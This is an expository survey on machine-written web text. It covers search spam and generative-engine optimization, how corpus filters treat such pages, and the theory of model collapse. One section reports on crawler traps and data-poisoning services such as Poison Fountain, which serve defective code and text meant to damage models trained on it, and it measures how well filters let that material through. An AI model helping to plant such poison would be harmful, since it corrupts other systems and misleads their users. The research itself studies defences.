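Search engines had trouble with mass-produced pages before language models became common. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues repeatedly ran 7,392 searches like "best headphones" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They did this for about a year, ending in September 2023.

In searches for the best product, pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo. For the same searches, they made up 18% of the results from a simple research search engine. This is a fairer comparison than a large sample of the web, where 2.35% of pages had affiliate links. Using that sample exaggerates the problem, because searches for the best product ought to return reviews, which often carry such links. Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links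 on average and more repetitive text.

Google's ranking updates removed some spam sites, but affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. Google's results still improved somewhat over the year. In 2023, Bing reduced the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy results by more than Google did, though from a much higher level. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers were taking turns adjusting to each other. They also expected generative AI to make spam harder to distinguish from ordinary content. Later Bing results from He and Govindan fit that prediction, though how-to searches and product searches are too different to compare directly.

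### What the rules forbid

In March 2024, Google (2024) announced policies against three practices: mass-producing pages to manipulate search rankings, reusing expired domains, and exploiting an established site's reputation to promote other content. The first policy covers pages made mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users, whether "automation, humans or a combination are involved", as quoted in *SlopShape* (2026). Google therefore allows machine-written pages but forbids some text written for machine readers. For example, a heating contractor can publish a useful article about whistling boilers written by a chatbot, but publishing thousands of useless ones to rise in the rankings breaks the rule even if people wrote them.

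Google's spam policy used to define spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate the search system "in order to rank highly". Since 15 May 2026, it has also covered attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land points out that this change extended existing rules to AI answers rather than adding new ones. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to appear in those answers. The policy's wording covers only Google Search, so it does not apply to a page aimed only at ChatGPT.

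Google says it enforces the rules with automated systems and human reviewers, and that sites that break them may rank lower. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google finished rolling out a spam update in June 2026, but the rollout alone doesn't show how many pages the update removed. The European Commission is investigating Google's anti-spam enforcement. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google calls the investigation misguided and cites a German court that dismissed a similar claim. The dispute suggests that some publishers have lost traffic because of enforcement, though not that enforcement has reduced spam overall.

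Publishers' responses are easier to see in China. After the state broadcaster's report on the fictitious Apollo-9 wristband, the country's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and later named malicious GEO marketing as a target. Tang and colleagues found that the share of the network's main Bilibili promotions with titles promising a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. But the number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall after the broadcast. Publishers switched many articles to other formats, such as answering a buyer's question.

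The bicycle brand's campaign changed over a few days in early September, around the time the regulator published a bulletin on GEO marketing. Some of the new articles warned that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained where the brand "really" stood. The timing suggests an attempt to evade the regulator, but the clients may also have asked for something new.

### From an answer back to the web

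Text that a chatbot cites can return to the web. The chatbot restates a claim, someone publishes the answer, a crawler collects the new page, and another chatbot cites it as a source. Researchers have evidence for several of these steps but have not followed one claim through all of them.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine or chatbot selects a machine-written page | Bing searches and the citation audit | Measured |
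| The answer repeats the page's claim | The "one king and four queens" hierarchy; Apollo-9 | Seen in individual cases; rate unknown |
| Someone publishes the answer | llms.txt files that still contain ChatGPT's citation markers | Seen in individual cases; rate unknown |
| A crawler collects the new page | Machine-written pages in Common Crawl | Measured for machine-written pages; inferred for repeated claims |
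| A chatbot cites the new page for the same claim | No traced example | Inferred |

Factually.co, a site in the citation audit, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that "Accuracy is hard." Pangram flagged all 28 of its cited pages as machine-written. Copilot cited 21 of them in answers about politics, more than from any other site with flagged pages. In those cases, one AI system used another's output as evidence. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not trace where the site's claims came from, so we can't tell whether any had already passed through a chatbot.

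Yu and colleagues warn of a self-reinforcing cycle, but their experiment did not create one, because GPT-5-nano wrote every search-optimized page from the original pages, never from earlier synthetic pages or answers. A test of the full cycle would publish each round's answers as new pages and let the model use them in the next round. Errors might then build up, or the model might keep correcting them using the original pages.

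Readers rarely click on sources, so they are unlikely to catch many errors by checking them. Copies can also make a false claim look well supported. The Chinese network often posted an article with the same title on a second platform within the hour, so a chatbot could find one advertiser's claim on several pages and treat those pages as independent sources. Tang and colleagues recommend that chatbots count such a cluster as a single source. That would help against paid campaigns, but not when unconnected people each publish a chatbot's answer on their own sites.

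## Do the filters that build training corpora stop it?

A page that no chatbot cites can still end up in a model's training data. If anything keeps it out, it will be the filters that corpus builders apply to Common Crawl's archives.

The leading laboratories don't publish their filters, so the evidence comes from open corpora. One of the best documented is FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl archives and which contains 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report that they trained small language models on different versions of the data and kept the processing steps that raised the models' scores on standard tests.

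*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that simple filtering rules removed 76% of the material its developers took from Common Crawl. But many such rules predate chatbots, and even FineWeb's newer ones are based on older pages. Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's thresholds by comparing a better and a worse version of a 2013 crawl, then tested them on a 2019 crawl, so the thresholds suit the junk of that time.

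### One article about a whistling boiler

The heating contractor's machine-written article on why boilers whistle has 700 words in neat paragraphs. It makes no obvious mistakes and adds nothing to the many similar pages already online. An old-fashioned spammer would instead have published a page that repeats "cheap boiler repair" next to the names of 200 towns.

FineWeb's first step extracts the main text from a page's code and drops menus, footers and lists of links. This may leave little or nothing of the spammer's page if it is mostly links, but it keeps the contractor's whole article. It may even discard the useful parts of the contractor's site, such as the opening hours and booking form, and keep only the filler.

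Next, a blocklist removes adult sites, and a language classifier scores each page from 0 to 1 for English. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. A long list of town names may score below that because it contains few ordinary English sentences, but the article is fluent English and passes easily.

The next filters apply rules on length, repetition and punctuation. Some of FineWeb's rules, including checks for too many symbols and for common words such as "the" and "of", come from earlier corpora. Penedo and colleagues added three more after testing 16 candidates.

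| FineWeb drops a page if | Tokens removed in testing |
|---|---|
| 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| 10% or more of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.5% |
| 67% or more of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.7% |

Language models write in complete sentences and seldom repeat a line, so the article passes all three tests, which the spammer's page could easily fail.

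Dolma, another open corpus, has similar rules. According to He and Govindan, it drops pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, and pages where more than half the lines don't end with a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. He and Govindan left this last rule out of their own study because it removed many valid pages with a lot of boilerplate, such as footers. The rule may therefore be more likely to remove a small club's home page than a tidy machine-written article.

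The fourth step removes near-duplicates. FineWeb breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in either. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so FineWeb uses MinHash, a method that reduces each page to 112 numbers. Two pages agree on any one of these numbers with probability s. FineWeb sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group:

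chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

FineWeb's deduplication has a 77% chance of identifying two pages as duplicates if their similarity is 0.75, the level it targets. The chance is above 99.9% at a similarity of 0.9 and 5% at 0.5.

This works well against a spammer who copies a page to 100 domains and changes a few words, but badly against rewriting. If a second contractor publishes the boiler article with every tenth word changed, half of the five-word runs in each version will contain a changed word. The similarity then falls to one-third and the chance of a match to 0.2%. Two contractors who ask a chatbot the same question will usually get articles that differ by more than one word in ten, so both will stay in the corpus.

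FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus several times. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all crawls, which cut the oldest crawls by as much as 90%. In the 2013 crawl, the text that remained was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, so uniqueness is evidently a poor sign of quality.

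FineWeb has no further quality check that matters here, so the boiler article gets in. Many newer corpora add a learned quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version of FineWeb, keeps only pages that score at least 3 out of 5 for educational value, which leaves 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

A filter that strict would remove most keyword spam, but also most other text. It favours subjects like history and education over business and travel, so a page that ranks dog trailers would probably fail. The boiler article is more likely to pass because it explains something in simple terms. Having been written by a language model might also help it.

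### Do quality classifiers favour machine-written text?

A quality classifier learns from examples of good and bad text. For several well-known classifiers, language models wrote the good examples or labeled which pages were good.

DCLM, a widely used open corpus, uses one of these classifiers. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language. The bad examples were random web pages.

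Of the 200,000 good examples IBM used to train its own classifier for GneissWeb, 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, how-to articles and similar texts written by the language model Mixtral (*GneissWeb*, 2025). The other 10,000 were web pages that a model had rated highly, and the bad examples were all web pages it had rated poorly. A classifier could do very well on this training set just by learning to distinguish Mixtral's prose from other text.

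Penedo and colleagues trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier differently. They had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, grade 460,000 pages from an early 2024 crawl, and trained the classifier to predict the grades. Most of those pages were probably human-written, so the classifier had little chance to learn what machine-written text looks like. It could still have learned any bias in Llama's grades, and language models may give higher grades to prose that resembles their own.

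These are reasons to expect a preference, but they don't show that one exists. The closest parallel is in retrieval, where Xion and Nejdl found that training retrievers on machine-written text usually made them prefer it.

Some corpus builders also filter out gibberish by keeping text that a language model predicts well. But detectors like Binoculars treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, so a predictability filter may favor machine-written pages.

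Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, ran the most direct test of learned classifiers so far. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same, and scored both versions with three classifiers. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with two classifiers from Nvidia.

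Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to 3 or higher, which would get them into the corpus. That is a lot, given that FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to grade 100 pages using the instructions that FineWeb-Edu's developers had given to Llama. On average, the human grades were 0.77 points lower than those of a later Llama model. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller, but the result suggests that the model tends to give higher grades than people do.

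The rewriting in this experiment changed both the author and the style, so either could have raised the scores. A person who rewrote the pages as encyclopedia entries might have raised them just as much. The rewrites also kept the information in the original pages, whereas filler may contain very little.

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine authors more directly, but with YouTube comments. The human comments dated from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. The researchers used 35 models to generate comments on the same videos, joined comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens, and ran them through filters modelled on those used by IBM and Nvidia. The filters removed duplicates, including passages with similar meanings, and text that was hard to read or too unpredictable.

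The filters kept the most text from the human comments and the most varied set of generated comments. In that generated set, up to about 15 models commented on each video. The researchers assigned each model one theme or manner of commenting, which several models could share. The filters removed more from simpler sets, such as comments from a single model. Educational scores were low for all the sets and differed little.

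So these filters penalized sameness, and machine-written text did well if it was varied enough. The varied set had an advantage because the researchers took its themes from the human comments. It is hard to say what this means for content farms. A farm may well use a single model, but each of its articles covers a different subject, and corpus filters assess articles individually rather than in bundles, as the comments were.

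He and Govindan provide some indirect evidence about real sites. They cleaned their pages with a relaxed version of Dolma's rules before running their detector, and every site they labelled machine-written still had at least 15 pages left. Many machine-written pages can therefore pass rules like these, but we don't know how many the rules removed.

None of these studies settles the question. For that, researchers would need to put ordinary machine-written web pages through a full pipeline and compare their survival rate with that of human-written pages. If p is the machine-written share of the crawl, m the survival rate of machine-written pages and h that of human-written pages, then:

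machine-written share of the corpus = p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose p is 24%, the estimate from Visokay and colleagues for August 2026. If the filters keep machine-written and human-written pages at the same rate, the corpus is also 24% machine-written. If they keep machine-written pages at twice the rate of human-written ones, the share rises to 39%, and if they keep them at half the rate, it falls to 14%.

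Machine-written pages probably pass the simple rules more often than the average page, since chatbots rarely produce the broken or repetitive text those rules remove. The 24% figure already reflects some of that advantage, because it excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The effect of learned classifiers is much harder to guess. A team with a good detector could measure this effect by running the detector on the same crawl before and after filtering.

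### Traps and poison

Some website owners use tools that publish text meant to harm crawlers. This is the clearest case of text written for machine readers, because the owners would rather no person saw it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of several of these tools through Common Crawl and into the filters.

A crawler trap, or tarpit, serves a crawler endless linked pages to waste its time. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on a trap called Iocaine and stopped it after 1,500 requests, when it still had 5,053 addresses to visit. Iocaine's pages have titles and links but no article. Another trap, Nepenthes, fills its pages using a Markov chain, a simple statistical method that picks each word based on what followed the preceding words in a sample text. The result resembles prose but makes no sense. These pages are written for machines, though no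 modern language model wrote them.

A data-poisoning service supplies plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes, meant to damage models that train on it. The researchers studied one called Poison Fountain, which generates new content for every request. Website owners can set up their sites to pass its output to crawlers.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found defects in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the texts. One text mentioned a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. One piece of code used only valid commands but had two branches swapped, so it discarded a value exactly when there was one to save.

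They then ran the code through the public pipeline that prepared training data for StarCoder2, a language model for programming. It kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the audited samples that got through, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The pipeline removes files that are near-duplicates, automatically generated or oddly formatted, but it doesn't test whether a program does what it should.

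That result assumes the code gets into public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers found their data. Poison Fountain itself serves the code to web crawlers. At least one other tool can upload poisoned code to GitHub automatically, but the researchers did not measure how much poisoned code GitHub contains.

Poison Fountain's text survived filtering less often than its code. FineWeb's pipeline kept 13.0% of the text, and the pipeline of C4, an older Google corpus, kept 50.8%. The same pipelines kept 8.7% and 15.3% of raw Common Crawl pages, but most of those pages were not in English, and the filters remove non-English pages whatever their quality. Among raw pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. So FineWeb removed considerably more of the poisoned text than of ordinary English pages, and C4 removed slightly less.

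However, almost all of FineWeb's removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, not from detecting the errors. Most of the poisoned text imitates technical documentation, and genuine technical documentation breaks that rule too. FineWeb kept 0.3% of the real documentation that Zhang and colleagues tested, compared with 1.6% of Poison Fountain's imitations.

DCLM's full pipeline kept only 0.1% of the poisoned text, but it also kept only 0.2% of the raw crawl. When run separately, its quality classifier scored 42.6% of the poisoned text above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. That may be because the classifier gives neat explanatory prose high scores, but this can't explain why 89.7% of Iocaine's pages, which contain no article, also scored above the threshold. In the full pipeline, earlier steps remove those pages before they reach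 the classifier.

*Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a set of English and French language models, reports that this classifier also gives high scores to questions from the standard tests developers use to compare models. If developers kept only the top 5% of pages, a model would be about 20 times as likely to be trained on one of those questions. The classifier seems to respond strongly to the form of a text, which may have little to do with whether the text is true or useful.

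The simple rules are also sensitive to a page's form. The three text pipelines kept less than 7% of the output from the traps Nepenthes and Iocaine, but 69% of the archived pages from a blogger's trap passed FineWeb's filters. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt that trap and varied the surface format of its pages one feature at a time. The share that passed FineWeb's filters ranged from 0% to 92%, although the text was always nonsense.

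When Zhang and colleagues had six language models check the content, using the same instructions as their human checkers, none agreed closely with the people about which samples were defective. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among the six and might do better, but running one on trillions of tokens would cost far more than a simple filter.

Some of this material has already entered Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues searched its archives from January to June 2026 for the output of eight publicly known traps and poisoning sites. They found 564 different documents from three of the sites, mostly from Nepenthes. That is a tiny number for an archive that adds around two billion pages in a single crawl. All three sites belonged to the tools' own developers, so the search doesn't measure how much comes from other people who install the tools.

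The researchers also searched FineWeb, whose latest version includes crawls up to June 2025. Of the 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured in the two crawls they searched, one was in FineWeb. That page includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language classifier scored it 0.985 for English. One page is about what we should expect, since the researchers' copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3% of archived Nepenthes pages.

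### Who lets the crawlers in?

Filters can only choose from what crawlers collect, and many publishers now turn crawlers away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

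The table shows the share that shut out CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

| Sites | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable news | 4.8% | 48.3% |
| Misinformation | 1.0% | 3.1% |

A robots.txt file is only a request, but some sites also refuse crawlers at the server. Reputable and misinformation sites differed less consistently in these refusals. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. The figures were 18.0% and 10.2% under the name of another Anthropic crawler. The gap in robots.txt files may therefore be larger than the gap in what crawlers can collect, at least for crawlers that sites recognize by name.

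Sites other than news sites also block crawlers. Zhang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's statement that more than a million of its customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. They also cite research showing that over 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

None of these figures separates machine-written sites from human-written ones, and people write plenty of misinformation. But anyone who publishes text for machine readers has an obvious reason to allow crawlers. Machine-written pages are also most common on sites that few others link to, so when well-known publishers block crawlers, the machine-written share of the remaining text should rise.

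Losing pages from established publishers probably increases the machine-written share of a crawl only slightly. In a hypothetical crawl of 100 pages, 20 come from established publishers and 80 from other sites. If 10% of the first group and 27% of the second are machine-written, the overall share is 23.6%. If half of the publishers' pages then disappear, the share rises to 25.1%. The loss of those ten pages is more serious than the increase, and no filter can restore them.

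Blocking mostly affects recent text. A newspaper that blocked CCBot in 2024 may still have years of articles in Common Crawl's older archives, which developers continue to use. Olmo 3, for example, uses crawls from 2013 to the end of 2024. A model trained on such a mixture can learn about the 2010s from reputable journalism, but for later events it has to rely more on sites that still allow crawlers, including sites that publish text for crawlers to read.

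## When does theory predict that models degrade on their own output?

Filters let some machine-written pages through, so each new model learns partly from the output of older ones. People then use the new model to write more pages, which later models learn from. Researchers worry that errors could build up over generations and lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

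That definition covers several different problems. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions, some of which conflict. Seven fall into four groups, and the eighth is the appearance of output unlike anything in the real data.

| Meaning | What happens over the generations |
|---|---|
| Rising error | The model predicts real text less well on average |
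| Lost rare cases | The model forgets uncommon facts, words and styles, though its average score may hardly change |
| Lost variety | The model's outputs become more alike |
| Slower gains from more data | A larger corpus improves the model less than it should, or not at all |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, took it as evidence that collapse is avoidable, because the error had stopped rising.

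### A bell curve that narrows

The simplest example uses a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in place of a language model. A mean and a variance, which measures spread, describe such a curve completely. Suppose the lengths of web pages about dog trailers follow a bell curve. A researcher fits a curve to the lengths of M pages, draws M new lengths from the fitted curve, discards the old ones and repeats the process with the new ones.

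The maximum-likelihood method sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the sample's mean fits the sampled lengths better than the true mean does. The expected shortfall is one part in M, and it compounds:

expected variance after t rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/M)^t

With 100 pages per round, an average of 0.99^50, or about 61%, of the variance remains after 50 rounds. A typical run keeps only a little over a third. The average is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few runs. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 pages per round, an average of 99.5% remains after 50 rounds.

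Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias, so the expected variance never changes. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1 if the process goes on forever. A typical run with 100 pages keeps about 60% of its variance after 50 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) avoids this problem by defining collapse by what is likely to happen in a single run.

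The same theorem shows that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from random drift in the mean, not from the shrinking variance. So even in this simple example, rising error and lost variety have different causes.

Collecting more data each round can prevent most of the loss. If the sample starts at 100 pages and doubles every round, the maximum-likelihood variance never loses more than about 2% on average. Ott (2025) proved in *Context Collapse* that simple models like this one collapse unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data. Training sets have grown quickly so far, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, but the supply of text will eventually limit this growth.

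Rare cases disappear sooner than variety as a whole. If only one of 1,000 pages about dog trailers discusses trailers for dogs with arthritis, and we draw 1,000 new pages from them at random, allowing repeats, there is a 37% chance that none of the new pages mentions arthritis. Once the subject is gone, further copying can't bring it back. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original corpus. A word that appeared five times should therefore last about a tenth as long as one that appeared 50 times.

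Total collapse, in which only one item survives, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. Taken literally, this means developers could train trillions of models on web-sized datasets before noticing total collapse. Subjects that only a few pages cover could still disappear much sooner.

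### The experiment behind the alarm

Much of the public alarm goes back to an experiment that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The tuned model read each passage of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process through nine generations.

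They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Tuning on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. The paper then gives the loss from training on generated text as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues say perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

The later models also generated text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model generated text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. But the model was very small and was trained on none of the original articles after the first round.

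In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. These models also trained for twice as long, so the original data may not be the only reason the drop was small. Even so, the result suggests that keeping a modest amount of human text makes a large difference.

The mathematical part of the paper uses no original data after the first round. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed a misprint in the formula that sets this condition. In the theory, collapse comes from errors caused by limited samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training. The experiment added another influence because the models generated text with beam search. This method looks for likely continuations, so their output would have contained too much common text even if they had learned the articles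 perfectly.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that old human-written pages stay on the web as new machine-written ones appear, so developers can train on both. They used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, to compare training on old and new data together with training on new data alone.

The first model learns from T real examples, each with d features and some random noise of variance σ². It then labels the same examples itself, with fresh noise added, and the next model learns from those labels. If each new dataset replaces the last, the expected error after n rounds is:

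error with replacement = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × n

If the new labels join all the earlier data instead, it is:

error with accumulation = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model. Noise from later rounds has less effect because each round's data is added to the data from all earlier rounds. The noise from round i affects only 1/i of the dataset, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/i².

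The table shows the errors for 10 features, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1. The middle column shows a compromise in which the dataset grows every round, but the latest model produces all of the text, or in this case all of the labels.

| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
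| 50 | 5.00 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The error in the middle column grows slowly but without limit, so a larger dataset is not enough. It must also keep the older data, including the original examples.

The bound depends on assumptions that the web only partly meets. It assumes that the true relationship is linear and never changes, that the features are independent and have equal variance, and that every round adds the same number of examples with the same amount of fresh, independent noise. Each round must also have at least two more examples than there are features. No new real data arrive, which makes the example harsher than the web in that respect.

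Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern with small language models trained on children's stories. Replacing the stories with model output raised the error each round, while adding the output to them kept the error level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the initial stories, so the experiment tested the effect of preserving a starting dataset rather than human writing. With an image model trained on faces, adding output to the existing data slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. Keeping old data may therefore protect average accuracy better than rare details.

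### Why a small synthetic share might still matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also studied linear regression but reached a much gloomier conclusion. They asked what happens as a dataset grows while its synthetic share stays fixed. When there are many more examples than features, the simplest version of their result is:

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. The fitted rule ends up a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the wrong one, and squaring that distance gives p²c².

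Dohmatob and colleagues warn that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough for collapse. This holds in the formula, but the effect is tiny until the model is already very accurate. With 100 features, a noise variance of 1 and c² equal to 1, a dataset of 10,000 examples gives an error of about 0.01, nearly all of it from noise. At a million examples, noise and synthetic data each contribute 0.0001, so more data can at most halve the error. At a synthetic share of 24%, the error that more data can't remove would be 576 times higher.

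The error levels off both here and in the accumulation result, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call that avoiding collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues call it collapse because more data no longer helps. Accumulation also counts as collapse under the stricter definition. After 50 rounds, the model in the table has 50 times as much data as the first model but a higher error. If all of that data had been real, the error would have been about 0.002 instead of 0.16.

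The researchers also make different assumptions about the quality of synthetic data. Under accumulation, the synthetic data come from models that learned from real examples, so a better first model produces better synthetic data. Ten times as many examples per round would cut the bound to about a tenth. Dohmatob and colleagues instead keep c² fixed as the dataset grows, as if machine-written text never improved. The accumulation result is the better guide if models' mistakes are mostly random and average out, while strong model collapse is more relevant if models keep repeating the same mistakes.

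Their experiments with language models don't settle which is closer to the truth. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on simple stories and found that adding synthetic stories slowed its improvement. They expected improvement to stop eventually but did not show this.

In their model, giving synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem. As the dataset grows, the best weight approaches zero, which amounts to discarding the synthetic data. Repeatedly mixing real and synthetic data restores the normal rate of improvement, but the result is still worse than training on the real data alone. Mixing also requires developers to know which data is real.

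Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so the theorem doesn't depend on who wrote a text. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking would count as synthetic even though a person wrote it, and an accurate page written by a chatbot might do little harm.

### Several models learning from one another

Most of this theory studies a single model that learns from its own output, but web pages come from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw the models as points, with arrows showing which ones learn from which. A stable source is either real data or a model that never changes. They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to the error it would have had with the same amount of real data.

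One paper proves that whether a model collapses depends on where its data ultimately come from. If a group of models learn only from one another, they all collapse. Any model that keeps learning from that group also collapses, even if it learns from real data too. A model that learns entirely from synthetic data can avoid collapse if every chain of models behind it receives data from a stable source.

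In one example, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from one of them and from real data. The fourth model collapses even if real data make up most of its training set. The isolated group's errors grow without limit, so even a small fixed share of its output eventually overwhelms the real data.

This result is fairly reassuring about models trained on the web, because nearly all of them learn from some human text. A chain of specialized models that train only on one another's output would be more dangerous. However, the proof assumes that each source keeps supplying at least a fixed share of the data, so the guarantee would no longer apply if the human share of new text kept falling towards zero. The result also does not establish how large the error becomes when it stays within limits.

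According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier paper, *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), suggested that models that all learn from one another can perform better but also become more alike. A developer that tested only accuracy could miss the increased similarity.

Other recent papers qualify the more optimistic results. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical regularity conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need more human data than earlier research implied.

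Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic in their August review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. They write that even a small synthetic share can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. The second claim is too strong for web-trained models. A collapsed model can't recover lost facts from its own output, but its developer can train a new model on an older crawl. Information is lost for good only if nobody kept the original pages. More usefully, Xie and Hu recommend watching for falling performance on rare subjects, because it drops early, and for common words becoming more frequent.

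### How well do the assumptions fit the web?

Using many generators helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten models supply equal amounts of the synthetic data in the formula for strong model collapse. The floor falls to a tenth of its former level if their errors are independent, but only to 55% if half of c² comes from mistakes they all share. Language models learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another, so they probably share many mistakes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports the general point that variety among models helps.

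Human selection and editing can also improve machine-written text. For example, a heating contractor who corrects a chatbot's article about boilers adds knowledge that the model lacked, which lowers c². Most of the theory treats synthetic data as raw model output, so it describes text from a content farm that publishes everything its model writes much better than it describes the contractor's article.

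The theory also assumes that the truth never changes, whereas new facts keep reaching the web. A model can't learn these facts from its own output, but it can write an accurate page about them after retrieving somebody else's report. Human-written pages also go out of date, so a developer that keeps a 2019 page about trailer prices to preserve human writing also teaches the model the wrong price.

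Developers can reduce p by filtering their data, and because the formula squares p, the benefit can be large. In the earlier example of a crawl that is 24% machine-written, a filter that cut the share to 14% would lower the floor by about two-thirds, while one that raised it to 39% would make the floor 2.6 times as high. These figures come from a formula for linear regression and don't predict the loss in a real language model, but they show why it matters which pages a filter keeps.

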